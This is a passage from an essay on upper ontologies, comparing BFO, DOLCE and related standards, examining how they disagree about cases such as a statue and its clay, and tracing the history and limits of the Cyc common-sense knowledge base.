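The first serious attempt at a standard upper ontology merged existing work. Around 2000, the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, sponsored a working group to produce one, and Niles and Pease proposed SUMO as a starting document. They gathered ontological material that was free to use, including the computer scientist John Sowa's top categories, James Allen's axioms about time and a philosophical theory of holes. They translated it into one formal language and combined it by hand. Where the sources disagreed, someone had to choose, as happened with the axiom separating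 objects from processes. SUMO found users, but the working group never issued a standard.

ISO took a different approach with its 21838 series, published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 1, which ISO published in August 2021, lists requirements that any top-level ontology has to meet but contains no ontology itself. ISO added BFO as Part 2 that November. Part 3 covers DOLCE, and Part 4 covers TUpper, which its developers assembled from ontologies inside existing standards.

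ISO lists a fifth part of ISO/IEC 21838 as a draft. It covers the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), whose developers combined theories from philosophy, linguistics and cognitive science. Almeida, Guizzardi and colleagues report in *gUFO* (2026) that people use UFO in many research and industrial projects. The German standards body DIN gives 31 August 2026 as the end of the public comment period in its entry for the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 21838-5* (2026).

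Jansen and Smith correctly say that the ISO standard confirms that BFO meets the requirements for a top-level ontology, but it confirms the same of DOLCE. An organisation that wants only one upper ontology must therefore choose on other grounds, as some have. A standards committee of the US Department of Defense and intelligence community has mandated BFO, and the Department of Homeland Security uses it to structure a department-wide store of data. A mandate gives users a shared vocabulary, which may be all they want, but it isn't evidence about disputed philosophical questions, such as what a statue is.

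### Seven ontologies and a flower

Even a single shared ontology may not lead to compatible models. *Foundational ontologies in action* explains that the special issue began with the observation that engineers working on the same topic with the same foundational ontology could produce models that contradicted each other. The organisers called this "puzzling if not discouraging", because an ontology is meant to prevent it. They asked the teams behind seven ontologies to model the same everyday cases, so that users could see how each ontology was meant to work. The seven were BFO, DOLCE, GFO, TUpper, UFO, YAMATO (a Japanese ontology) and the Generalized Upper Model (GUM), which came out of work on language processing.

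In one case, a flower is red in summer and brown in autumn. All seven teams treated the flower as an individual thing. They had no consensus about its colour:

| Ontology | Does the flower have a colour of its own? | What "red" stands for |
|---|---|---|
| BFO and GFO | Yes | A universal, of which the flower's colour is an instance |
| DOLCE | Yes | A region in a space of colours |
| UFO | Yes | A class to which the colour's value belongs |
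| YAMATO | Yes | The value of the flower's colour |
| GUM | No | A quality that is not peculiar to this flower |
| TUpper | No | No separate thing, since colours are not entities in the model |

The table reflects what each team wrote, and the same ontology might allow other models. Most databases could store the flower's colour under any of these schemes. A program that checks sentences would find it harder to handle one like "the flower's colour changed". Guarino (2017), in *BFO and DOLCE*, recalls that this sentence troubled him and his colleagues when they designed DOLCE. They liked the idea of tropes, but if the flower's colour is a particular redness, that redness disappears in autumn and a brownness replaces it, so the flower has changed but no colour has. To make the ordinary sentence true, they gave the flower a single lasting colour that moves from one region of colour space to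 another. BFO's developers later adopted a similar view, so rival teams sometimes converge.

In the second case, Mr Potter, the teacher of class 2C, resigns at the start of the spring break, and Mrs Bumblebee replaces him when it ends. Did the role of teacher of 2C exist during the break?

In BFO, a role depends on the person who has it, much as a smile depends on a face, so no role exists while nobody fills it. In DOLCE and YAMATO, a role is a concept, which can exist without anyone playing it. Now take the sentence "the role of teacher of 2C was vacant during the break", and suppose a translator renders it as

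∃r (TeacherRole2C(r) ∧ ExistsDuringBreak(r) ∧ ¬∃x HasRole(x, r)).

Everyone involved agrees about who taught the class and when, but the formula contradicts the axioms under BFO's account of roles and can be true under DOLCE's. A school that used BFO could still record the vacancy, for example as a fact about its staffing plan, but whoever translated the sentence would have to know to record it that way.

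### Translating between BFO and DOLCE

A few upper ontologies can work nearly as well as one only if people can translate between them. BFO and DOLCE should be relatively easy to translate between, because their builders started at about the same time and knew one another, and both ontologies separate lasting objects from unfolding processes. Guarino writes that he and Smith agreed several times that aligning the two would be useful, but that the real work never started.

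Guarino, who describes himself as having "the soul of a pragmatic engineer", sets aside the argument about realism and asks which distinctions help people make their assumptions clear. He thinks DOLCE and BFO could each borrow from the other, and he would add some of BFO's work on boundaries and places to DOLCE. He finds BFO's separate category of dispositions confusing. In his view, a glass's crystalline structure already explains why it breaks, so there is no need for a further entity called its fragility.

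One of his examples is a direct conflict. In the version of BFO he examined, the bond between two married people is a single quality that belongs to both of them. DOLCE has an axiom under which a quality belongs to only one thing:

BelongsTo(q, x) ∧ BelongsTo(q, y) → x = y

A reasoner given this axiom and BFO's description of Ann and Bob's marriage will conclude that Ann is Bob. Guarino proposes replacing the bond with two commitments, Ann's to Bob and Bob's to Ann. BFO would then have to give up the single bond, and DOLCE would have to revise another axiom, under which a thing has each of its qualities for as long as it exists, because Ann was not committed to Bob before she met him. This conflict can probably be resolved, since nobody seems to care much about keeping either axiom.

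OntoCommons, a European project on industrial data, later worked on the alignment in detail and reported the results in *D2.7 TRO Final Release* (2024). The researchers defined BFO's terms in DOLCE's vocabulary, then checked which of BFO's axioms followed, both by hand and with theorem provers (programs that search for proofs). For instance, they defined a BFO material entity as a DOLCE endurant that lasts longer than an instant and always shares at least part of its location with some matter.

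Much carried over, including location, existence at a time, participation in a process and the rule that a part of a part of a process is part of the process. But the researchers defined only 12 of BFO's 23 basic relations. The version of DOLCE they used has no relation of earlier to later, so "the fever began before the rash" can't be translated unless somebody extends DOLCE. Unlike BFO, DOLCE also doesn't distinguish points, lines and surfaces by their dimensions. These are gaps rather than disagreements, and more work could fill many of them.

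The axioms that OntoCommons lists nearly settle whether BFO treats the statue and its clay as one thing, which the comparisons of BFO and DOLCE by category left unclear. If two material entities occupy the same region at the same time, each is part of the other. If two things are ever parts of each other, and neither is an aggregate of objects, they are one thing. The statue and the clay occupy the same region on Tuesday, so in BFO the statue is the clay. In DOLCE, the clay constitutes the statue and the two are different things. ISO has standardised both ontologies, yet a program using BFO's axioms would accept "the statue is the clay" and a program using DOLCE's would reject it.

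The researchers considered discarding one of the two objects in translation. They could keep the clay and rewrite every statement about the statue as one about the clay, so that "the sculptor made a statue on Tuesday" became something like "the clay became a statue on Tuesday". They saw no equally simple way to choose between a wall and its bricks, because in DOLCE each is part of the other.

The translation left some things in what the researchers call an ontological "limbo". In BFO, every particular is either a continuant or an occurrent. DOLCE includes qualities of processes, such as the speed of a walk. Under the translation, these count as particulars but fit neither category.

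The project had chosen a third ontology, EMMO, for work on materials, and it differs from BFO more than DOLCE does. Everything in EMMO belongs to one basic sort, and its axioms use two basic relations, parthood and causation. The researchers ran out of time to translate directly between EMMO and BFO. They suggest going through DOLCE, which would presumably compound the losses.

People who work on such alignments often accept *ontological pluralism*, the view that science should keep several ontologies, even mutually inconsistent ones, and translate between them where it can. This looks sensible for exchanging data. A record of a patient's location should translate from BFO to DOLCE without loss, and a careful engineer can keep the doubtful cases out. But pluralism fits badly with truth-checking, because a statement can't be true under DOLCE and false under BFO. A program shouldn't report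 one ontology's answer about the statue as a fact, whether the two ontologies really disagree or, as Hirsch might say, only use words differently.

### Whether an electron fits

Michael DeBellis, an ontologist in San Francisco, thinks BFO fails for a simpler reason. BFO's developers claim that it describes what cells, molecules and electrons have in common. In *Foundational Limits*, DeBellis gives several reasons why BFO cannot accommodate electrons, and argues that it is therefore not a foundation for all science.

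His first concerns identity. BFO's continuants are individual things, but two electrons have exactly the same mass and charge, and in an entangled pair it often makes no sense to ask which is which. This is a serious problem because BFO's axioms use ordinary logic, in which any two things are distinct individuals, and some philosophers of physics deny that electrons are individuals at all. The question is not settled, though, and Simon Saunders argued in a 2003 paper that DeBellis cites that electrons can be distinct without being distinguishable one at a time. For example, the two electrons in the lowest energy level of a helium atom have opposite spins. Nothing has a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two of them, even if nobody can say which is the first.

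DeBellis points to experiments in which electrons passing through two slits form an interference pattern, as waves do, but arrive at the screen one spot at a time, as particles do. He infers that no single category captures what an electron is. But BFO has no categories called "wave" and "particle", so its users don't have to choose between them. They could call the electron a continuant with dispositions to behave differently in different experiments. DeBellis argues that treating it as a process or a role only moves the problem, but he doesn't discuss dispositions, which BFO usually uses to describe such behavior.

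He also argues that an electron has no definite state until somebody measures it, whereas in BFO things have their properties regardless of measurement. His view of the electron is one interpretation of quantum mechanics. In another, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952, every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. Each electron goes through one slit, while its wave goes through both. Many physicists dislike this theory, partly because one particle can instantly affect another far away. But it makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics for the experiments DeBellis describes, so they do not rule it out.

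DeBellis's boldest argument rests on a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. He illustrates it with a room where the blond people from Massachusetts cannot outnumber all the people from Massachusetts. He says that nature violates this kind of rule, and that classical logic therefore fails for electrons.

A slightly longer rule makes it easier to see what goes wrong. Take any three properties A, B and C. Anyone in the room who has A but not C either has B or lacks it. So that person belongs either to the group with B but not C or to the group with A but not B, and therefore

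N(A, not C) ≤ N(A, not B) + N(B, not C).

Physicists can prepare many pairs of electrons whose spins always come out opposite when measured along the same direction. Let A, B and C mean that the first electron would give the result "up" along directions at 0°, 60° and 120°. Nobody can measure two of these at once on one electron, but measuring its partner along the second direction seems to reveal the other result. Quantum mechanics predicts "A, not B" in 12.5% of pairs, "B, not C" in 12.5% and "A, not C" in 37.5%. Under the rule, the last figure could be at most 25%. Experiments of this type agree with quantum mechanics.

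The rule about the room still holds for anything that either has or lacks each of A, B and C. The experiments show that at least one assumption about the electrons is false. Perhaps it wasn't settled from the start whether each electron had A, B and C, or perhaps measuring one electron affects the other, as in Bohm's theory. Bell used classical logic to derive from the assumptions a limit that quantum mechanics violates, so if classical logic failed for electrons, we could no longer rely on his proof. DeBellis himself states the more modest conclusion, that no theory can keep both locality and realism, before he states his conclusion about logic.

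He claims more broadly that science has no unified ontology to discover. He correctly notes that general relativity and quantum mechanics are incompatible, but physicists generally treat the conflict as a problem to solve. He also describes population dynamics and evolutionary game theory as irreconcilable, although Josef Hofbauer showed in 1981 that a central equation of evolutionary game theory is mathematically equivalent to a standard model of population dynamics.

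A smaller objection to BFO remains. One of the BFO axioms that OntoCommons lists allows a thing to occupy at most one region of space at a time. This fits Bohm's interpretation, in which electrons always have definite positions. On an interpretation where an unmeasured electron has no definite position, a user must either assign it the whole region over which its wave spreads or leave its location out. If an ontology also required every material thing to have a location, a program using it would reject "the electron had no position before the measurement", which would commit it to one side of a question that physicists still dispute. Since Smith regards categories as hypotheses, BFO's developers could revise such an axiom if physics gave them reason to, but the program could not revise it.

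DeBellis would prefer a thin common layer, with labels for information such as authorship and a few general terms such as "person" and "has part". Because this layer would contain hardly any axioms, it would avoid most disputes, but a program could use it to reject hardly anything. Adding axioms to "has part" would reopen the dispute over the statue and its clay.

### Useful ontologies that disagree

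Upper ontologies can still be useful. Keet and Khan's *Foundational Ontologies* cites two studies of whether they help. One, conducted by Keet, looked at people building ontologies for particular subjects, and the other looked at people designing data models for software. Both found that people did better work when they used an upper ontology. The studies used different upper ontologies, including BFO, DOLCE and UFO, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on using the true one. An ontology that makes designers ask whether "teacher" names a person or a role can save them from a mistake, even if its theory of roles is wrong.

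Some upper ontologies also suit a given task better than others. In another case from the special issue, a man walks, speeds up and breaks into a run. Most of the teams treated his walk as an event with fixed properties, which makes it hard to describe a speed that rises continuously. The models in TUpper, GUM and UFO had a stretch of faster walking between the walk and the run. YAMATO has processes that can change as they unfold, so its team could describe the acceleration directly. But gUFO, a simplified version of UFO designed by Almeida and colleagues, lets users describe kinds of kinds, which helps a biologist whose database is about species as well as animals.

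None of these ontologies can reliably settle a question that divides their builders. Such questions may still have answers, just as atoms existed while scientists spent most of the nineteenth century arguing about whether they did. But specialists built both BFO and DOLCE with care, and ISO accepted both, so neither careful construction nor an official standard is enough to make an ontology right about statues. A program that relies on DOLCE to mark "the statue is the clay" false has no better grounds than one that relies on BFO to mark it true.

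## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

BFO and DOLCE mainly cover the most general categories and leave facts about weddings, hospitals and supermarkets to others. Douglas Lenat took the opposite approach with Cyc because he thought a machine needed millions of ordinary facts, and that his team could deal with philosophical problems as they came up. Such problems appeared almost at once, and how the team handled them shows how far a working system can get without settling them.

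### Entering knowledge by hand

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. He wanted to improve on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. These programs often worked well within their speciality but gave absurd answers outside it. Lenat liked to tell how a medical program had diagnosed his rusty car with measles.

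Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argue in *CYC* that people avoid such mistakes by falling back on more general knowledge when their special knowledge runs out. This general knowledge includes the sort of facts found in an encyclopedia and the common sense its writers assume readers already have, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also draw analogies with remote subjects, as when a doctor who is stuck thinks of an infection as an invading army and tries to contain it.

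Lenat and his colleagues planned to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988, one of each kind they could distinguish, and 30,000 by 1993. Encoding a paragraph took one person about a day. The later articles were supposed to go faster, because a person could copy the entry for a similar thing and edit it. After that, they expected the program to have enough knowledge to read text on its own, and Lenat compared the years of typing to priming a pump.

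Cyc at first stored its information about each thing in a *frame*, a form with labelled slots. Even a short sentence was hard to enter, as Lenat and colleagues show with the example "Grebes have small wings" (grebes are diving birds). The sentence could mean that a grebe's wings are small in absolute size, small compared with other water birds' wings, or small compared with the grebe's other body parts. They found six readings and gave each its own slot. In the article they were encoding, the sentence had the sixth meaning, that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than a typical water bird's.

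Within a few years the team had turned from what encyclopedias state to what they leave out. Provo (2022), in *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams*, describes the routine: staff read an encyclopedia entry or a newspaper article, entered its facts, and then entered whatever its writer had assumed the reader already knew. By the time of Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, they had written about a million such assertions, using about 100,000 concepts. Here are three of them, paraphrased:

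- You have to be awake to eat.
- Nobody can remember an event that is still in the future.
- Half of a lump of peanut butter is itself a lump of peanut butter, but half of a table is not a table.

These statements are uncontroversial, but writing them as axioms still raises philosophical questions. The third needs a distinction between stuff and objects, which DOLCE makes and BFO doesn't. An early version of Cyc had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, and the program inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. This is a form of the puzzle of the statue and the clay, and the builders had to add a rule about which changes a statue can survive.

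### Why the builders gave up numbers

The people who wrote Cyc's assertions originally gave each one a numerical *certainty factor*. In *Cyc: A Midterm Report* (1990), R. V. Guha and Lenat explain why the project stopped using these numbers. Suppose one person scores two assertions 95 and 94 only to show that the first is slightly more certain, and another person scores two others 94.6 and 94.4 for the same reason. Both of the second person's scores fall between the first person's. If an assertion from one person conflicts with an assertion from the other, the program will use the difference in scores to choose between them, although neither person compared the two.

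Four assertions make six pairs, and the people who wrote them had thought about two of those pairs. A million assertions make about 500 billion pairs. The numbers assigned to rules also stopped measuring anyone's confidence once the builders of expert systems fell into the habit, described by Lenat, of adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would narrowly override another.

In the simpler replacement, an assertion was true by default, and an author could add a second assertion that the first was less likely than some other where their relative likelihood mattered. Most pairs of assertions had no ranking, which was closer to what the authors knew. Cyc kept numbers only where real statistics existed.

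This seems the right decision for facts about noses and hearts, but it means that a person who is 55% confident of a claim and a person who is 99% confident of it will both enter it as true by default. This matters little for "you can usually see people's noses". But when a philosophical claim divides the experts almost evenly, the entry leaves out that disagreement, which is the most important thing about the claim.

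### Arguments for and against

Guha and Lenat treated only about 5 percent of Cyc's knowledge as true without exception. The rest could have exceptions that nobody had listed. An assertion could therefore be true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default or false without exception.

To decide whether to accept a statement, the program collected arguments for and against it. An argument was like a proof, except that it could use default assertions and so could fail. The program ignored any argument that a known fact undermined, and accepted the statement if one of the remaining arguments for it took priority over every remaining argument against it. Further axioms set these priorities.

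Suppose that Pip is a penguin. The program has an argument that Pip can fly, because Pip is a bird and birds fly by default. It also has an argument that Pip can't fly, because penguins are flightless by default. Penguins are a narrower class than birds, and a common rule is to favor the argument about the narrower class, so the program concludes that Pip can't fly. In ordinary logic, the rules about birds and penguins would have produced a contradiction, from which anything follows.

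Default reasoning would also have allowed some of the sentences that a stricter program rejects. If "only objects move" were a default, an author could add that storms move too, and the program would accept the weather report.

But a default allows for exceptions, and a philosophical disagreement is usually about the rule. Cyc's 1990 design treated people and tables as chunks of space-time, which gave them temporal parts. An endurantist thinks that no object has temporal parts, not that Lenat is an unusual object that lacks them, as Pip is an unusual bird.

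Comparing arguments can even settle such a question by accident. If one author enters "objects have no temporal parts" and another enters "people have temporal parts", the rule about narrower classes favours the second, since people are a narrower class than objects. If the first author had written about people and the second about objects, the program would have reached the opposite conclusion about Lenat. The preference makes sense for penguins because whoever wrote the rule about penguins knew about birds and was correcting the general rule, but two philosophers who disagree about people aren't correcting each other in that way.

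### Causes and the label "basic"

The midterm report also gives axioms about causation, which Guha and Lenat did not try to define. Rule writers marked some if-then rules as causal and left others unmarked. For instance, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but a rule writer would mark only the rule that infers a storm from low pressure.

One axiom concerns *ground facts*, which are statements about particular things, such as "this cup broke at noon". It says that every ground fact describing an event either has a cause or carries the label "basic". In simplified notation:

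∀f (EventFact(f) → Basic(f) ∨ ∃g Causes(g, f))

Without the label, this would be close to the principle of sufficient reason, the view that nothing happens without a reason why it happens that way and not another. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz made the principle famous, and philosophers still disagree about it. David Hume objected that we can conceive of something beginning to exist without a cause, so denying the principle leads to no contradiction. Defenders reply that people never accept "no reason at all" as an explanation when a cup breaks, and that accepting it elsewhere would be arbitrary.

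The exemption lets an author end a chain of causes by labelling its first event. If the cup broke because it fell, and it fell because somebody knocked it, the knock needs a cause too. Without the exemption, a program would have to assume an unnamed cause for the first event in every chain, then a cause of that cause, and so on.

However, calling an event "basic" can mean either that nothing caused it or only that the author chose not to trace its causes further back. Somebody who labels "Maria was hungry at noon" as basic surely means the second. The formula is the same in both cases, so a program that reads the label can't determine whether the event had no cause or just no recorded cause.

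By allowing the label "basic", the builders also conceded that the axiom on its own rules out nothing, because any event that seems to violate it can be made to comply by adding the label. The program's conclusions about causes then depend on who may apply the label and when.

Suppose, for example, that a radium atom decays at 3:04 in the afternoon and nobody has labelled the fact as basic. If the program leaves unlabelled facts open, it concludes only that the decay was basic or had a cause, which is not very informative. If it applies the closed-world assumption to the label, it treats every unlabelled fact as not basic and concludes that something caused the atom to decay. Under the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determined the moment of decay, while in Bohm's theory the exact positions of the particles did. The program's conclusion would therefore agree with Bohm's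 theory because an employee had not filled in a label.

Human choices are even harder to represent. Suppose Maria resigns from her job. A determinist would look for causes in her circumstances and her brain. In a 1964 lecture defending free will, Roderick Chisholm argued that the person, not any earlier event, causes such a decision. Cyc's axiom treats causes as facts, so it cannot name Maria herself as the cause. An author who agreed with Chisholm would have to label her decision "basic", which groups it with events that nothing caused, and Chisholm would have rejected that description.

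### From one pool to many microtheories

In the early design, authors had to strip each assertion of its context and add it to one common pool. This was difficult because most common sense holds only in ordinary circumstances. For example, you can see people's noses only if there is enough light and you aren't blind. By 1995, the builders had placed every assertion in an explicit context called a *microtheory*, a bundle of assertions that share assumptions. Each microtheory had to be consistent with itself but could contradict others. Lenat compares the result to a suit of armour made of small rigid plates with flexible joints between them.

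He mentions a fictional context in which vampires prowl at night. Cyc's language has an operator, usually written *ist*, for "is true in", which makes it possible to state both of these:

ist(DraculaStory, Vampire(dracula))

ist(RealWorld, ¬∃x Vampire(x))

They don't contradict each other, since each applies only in its own microtheory. An assertion can be moved from one microtheory to another if its assumptions are included. "You can see people's noses", moved into a microtheory about total darkness, becomes "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses", which is true in the dark but useless there. Likewise, "Dracula is a vampire" becomes "if the story is accurate, Dracula is a vampire", which even people who don't believe in vampires can accept.

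Lenat applied the same method to time, space, causation and substance. He explains that philosophers had failed for four millennia to agree on a general theory of any of these, so the team instead wrote several small theories, each good enough for common cases, and gave each its own microtheory. Cyc could therefore contain both an endurantist microtheory and a perdurantist one. "Lenat during 1990 is a part of Lenat" would be true in the perdurantist microtheory and false in the endurantist one. When the sentence moved between them, it would become "if people have temporal parts, Lenat during 1990 is a part of Lenat", which both schools would accept.

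Using microtheories is a real advance over a single set of axioms, because people can enter their own position without deleting a rival's. But Cyc answers every question from a particular microtheory, which the user or a programmer has to select. The choice is easy when somebody asks whether there are vampires, since they want to know about the real world. For Lenat's temporal parts, choosing the microtheory amounts to choosing the answer. The *ist* operator does not help with that choice, because it shows what each microtheory contains, not which one is right.

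Choosing the right microtheory also became hard in practice. Cyc had hundreds of long-lived microtheories in 1995 and more than 20,000 microtheories by about 2010, some of them 50 levels deep in a hierarchy. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran studied the version of Cyc released to researchers and reported in 2010 that a trained ontologist could take several minutes to find the right place for one piece of knowledge. In a 1998 report, Lenat listed twelve ways in which contexts differ, including time, place, culture, topic and justification. A user who knew all twelve could narrow down a question about voting ages, but time and place don't help narrow down a question about whether numbers exist.

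The hierarchy limits disagreement in another way. Conesa and colleagues found that every microtheory in the research version came under one called BaseKB and inherited its assertions. If an assertion in BaseKB holds without exception, denying it in a lower microtheory makes that microtheory inconsistent. The most general categories belong at the top, as do axioms such as the one that nothing is both a set and a collection. This constraint makes microtheories less useful for philosophical disputes, which are mostly about what belongs at the top.

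### Whose common sense?

Lenat and his colleagues called their subject "consensus reality", the things that everybody knows and assumes everybody else knows. Alison Adam, a British scholar of gender and technology, asked in *Artificial Knowing* (1998) who "everybody" was. She drew on feminist epistemology, particularly its criticism of the philosopher's formula "S knows that p", where S could be anyone. Adam argued that S is always somebody in particular, whose position in society affects what they notice and whether others believe them. She thought that S in Cyc was a group of educated professionals much like its builders, and that the word "consensus" obscured this.

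The builders had been more open about this than the phrase suggests. Their 1990 book labeled Cyc's default beliefs "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Adam took that as support for her criticism. Cyc could record other people's differing beliefs, but only as beliefs, while it used its builders' beliefs as facts.

Her argument can't show that any given assertion is false, since people have to be awake to eat no matter who enters that fact. It has more force against the checks that Lenat proposed to sell. He suggested using Cyc to clean up company databases by flagging violations of common sense, such as employees who appear to have been hired before birth or to have several spouses at the same time. In Senegal or Malaysia, a man may legally have two wives, so a personnel file that lists both can be accurate. The check would flag that correct record because of where the people who wrote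 the rule lived.

Adam also objected that Cyc covered only knowledge that can be put into sentences, which leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle or calming a baby. Lenat replied to such critics that a program doesn't need a body to reason about bodies, and he was probably right for the narrower purpose of checking sentences.

Defenders of Cyc can answer the complaint about spouses by pointing to microtheories. An author can put the one-spouse rule in a microtheory for countries where it holds, and culture was one of Lenat's twelve dimensions. This is a good answer once somebody has noticed the problem, but Adam argued that people seldom notice assumptions that everyone in their group shares. The spouse example appeared in a leading computing magazine without a qualification.

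Lenat's second defence was that a poor choice of top categories only makes a knowledge base longer. He illustrated this in 2022 with a memory of Tokyo in 1986. Japan's Electronic Dictionary Research programme had divided the world at the top level into things with souls and things without, and had put large trees in the first category and small trees in the second. The researchers still had to say that both kinds of tree have roots and need water, so they wrote two rules where Cyc had one.

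Lenat was right about roots and water, since a program can derive that an oak needs rain from either set of categories. But the Japanese system would also accept "large trees have souls", and adding more rules about roots would not change that. Lenat's defence concerns how much work a choice of category creates, and it applies only to statements on which both sets of categories lead to the same conclusion.

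Provo quotes a 1991 proposal by Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, that would have avoided the issue. Smith suggested that the builders keep the English articles they were encoding, which they threw away, and use the formal structures as an index to them. A reader who asked about souls would then get the passages on souls, and indexing a passage, even badly, doesn't label it true or false. Provo sees a resemblance to Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and Cyc is directly connected to such projects through Guha. He left Cyc in the mid-1990s and helped create RDF, a standard format for linked data on the web, and later Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages.

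### Forty years later

Guha and Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by reading around the end of 1995. In 1995, Lenat expected this to happen within about ten years. Cyc never learned by reading on the scale he had planned. In 2016, when a new company called Lucid was going to sell Cyc, Lenat spoke of its "doneness" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. He meant that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialities such as finance or oncology.

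Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025) is a history of the project written as an obituary. By Liu's count, the knowledge base reached about 30 million assertions, or rules, and took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years to build. Liu finds no evidence that the result had general intelligence and says that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, made matters worse.

Wolfram (2023) is far kinder in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. He places Lenat in a line from Aristotle and Leibniz and calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment". He also says he never managed to use Cyc himself, though he knew Lenat and runs a company that sells computable knowledge.

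Cyc had paying customers. From 2007 it helped doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, search patient records. A doctor typed a request such as "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and chose among fragments that the program suggested, which it then assembled into a formal query. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions the program used to answer queries were already in Cyc. If so, general knowledge could be reused in a specialist field, as he had predicted in 1985. Cycorp did not publish enough for anyone else to confirm the figure.

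The record contains very little evidence that contested philosophy had much to do with the outcome. Cyc got the melted statue wrong until somebody added a rule. The largest redesign, around 1990, replaced frames with a richer logical language because frames couldn't express sentences like "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", which is a problem about grammar more than about what exists. Lenat reported in 2015 that the upper ontology had been stable for years. If bad top categories had been ruining the applications, the builders would probably have kept changing them.

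Other causes are easier to find. The work was expensive and slow. The team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including discussion and testing. Reasoning was also slow. Cyc's language was so expressive that no program could draw every valid conclusion from it, and Lenat says the team gave up completeness for that reason. They wrote more than 1,000 reasoners for particular types of problem. The general reasoner, meant to handle the rest, was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and they switched it off in 2010.

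Cyc's incomplete reasoning also limited its ability to check whether claims were true. If a complete reasoner finds no contradiction, there isn't one, but Cyc could miss a contradiction that took too many steps to reach in the time allowed. A user could therefore never be sure that a claim Cyc reported as "undetermined" was actually left open by its knowledge base.

Cyc also had trouble reading English. Cycorp's own researchers reported in 2006 that a system for translating English sentences into Cyc's language got about half of them right. Lenat had argued in 1995 that a program could never use statistics to work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and that it would need hand-written knowledge. This claim was central to the project, and it was wrong. Language models now handle such sentences easily, though nobody typed in facts about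 police for them.

Secrecy makes this harder to assess. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to Cyc's approach, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, its free version, in 2017. Without tests by outsiders, no one can say how often the program gave a wrong answer, let alone how many of those errors came from a philosophical commitment.

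A broader philosophical explanation may still be right. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, thought that projects like Cyc had inherited the mistaken theory that thinking is calculation with explicit statements. According to Provo's summary, Brian Cantwell Smith traced them to the assumption that the world consists of discrete, well-defined objects with clear properties and relations. If they were right, Cyc would have failed whether it adopted endurantism, perdurantism or another such view, because the mistake was writing the world down as axioms at all. The success of language models fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the more mundane explanation that a machine can read a trillion words in less time than people need to type a few million rules.

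### Joining Cyc to language models

Lenat's last paper, written with Marcus in 2023 shortly before his death, proposes combining language models with Cyc. Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI would need, including explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against, keeping track of contexts and knowing the sources of its beliefs. They argue that language models were fluent but unreliable at these, while Cyc could do most of them but couldn't read well. Their claim about how badly language models reason has become outdated faster than their others. Wanting an explanation that people can inspect is as reasonable as it was then, and Chaudhri and colleagues still describe a comprehensive knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc as an unmet goal of the field.

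In this partnership, a language model could translate English into Cyc's language and suggest new assertions for people to review. Cyc could produce reliable sentences for training the model, and could check the model's statements and reject the false ones. Lenat and Marcus say that people at Cycorp checked by hand whether each axiom was true by default and which microtheory it belonged in before entering it.

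That care would make Cyc a better reference than most for facts that people agree on. If a model's output says that an employee started work before she was born, a reasoner with Cyc's assertions can flag the error and show exactly why it is wrong. But checking a sentence about temporal parts or uncaused events requires first choosing a microtheory. In a joint system, the language model that translates the sentence would probably also make that choice, several thousand times a day, and neither the formula nor the proof would show users why it chose one microtheory over another.

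## Brittleness in truth-checks and in goals

Lenat built Cyc to overcome the *brittleness* of expert systems. A brittle program works well until it encounters a case its builders did not foresee, then fails abruptly. Programs that check statements against an ontology can be brittle for several unrelated reasons, some of them not philosophical. If a program also acts on its ontology, as a robot would, the same faults can change its goals.

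### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes the knowledge base lacks a fact. *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies* (Álvez, Lucio and Rigau, 2015) tested translations of SUMO into first-order logic. A theorem prover could not derive from two of these translations that humans can reason. Álvez and colleagues used the provers' results to improve the axioms, and the statement followed from the next version. A closed-world program using either earlier version would have marked "humans can reason" false.

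A knowledge base can also contradict itself, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this *explosion*. Suppose the knowledge base contains both "the storm moved" and "the storm did not move". From the first, the program can derive "the storm moved or the moon is cheese", because an "or" statement is true if either half is. From that and "the storm did not move", it can derive "the moon is cheese". The same steps work for any statement, unless the program uses a logic that tolerates contradictions.

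Other failures occur because a thing fits none of the available categories. "Boeing designed the 747 in the 1960s" is about a type of aircraft, not any particular plane. Almeida and colleagues note that BFO has no support for types, apparently because of its realism, and they expect this to cause trouble in some subjects, including social ones. A BFO user could treat the 747 as a set of blueprints. That works for the sentence about Boeing, but it makes "the 747 has four engines" false, because blueprints have no engines.

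Finally, a program can reject a true statement because of a contested axiom, as might have happened with the storm. The Provenance Ontology, a vocabulary for recording where data came from, includes plans, which are a similar case. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) considers what would happen if an engineer put plans under both of BFO's top categories, continuants and occurrents. Nothing in BFO can be both, so there could be no plans, and a program would reject "the surgeon had a plan". Most people would blame the engineer, but a perdurantist, who thinks that lasting things do unfold in time, could blame BFO.

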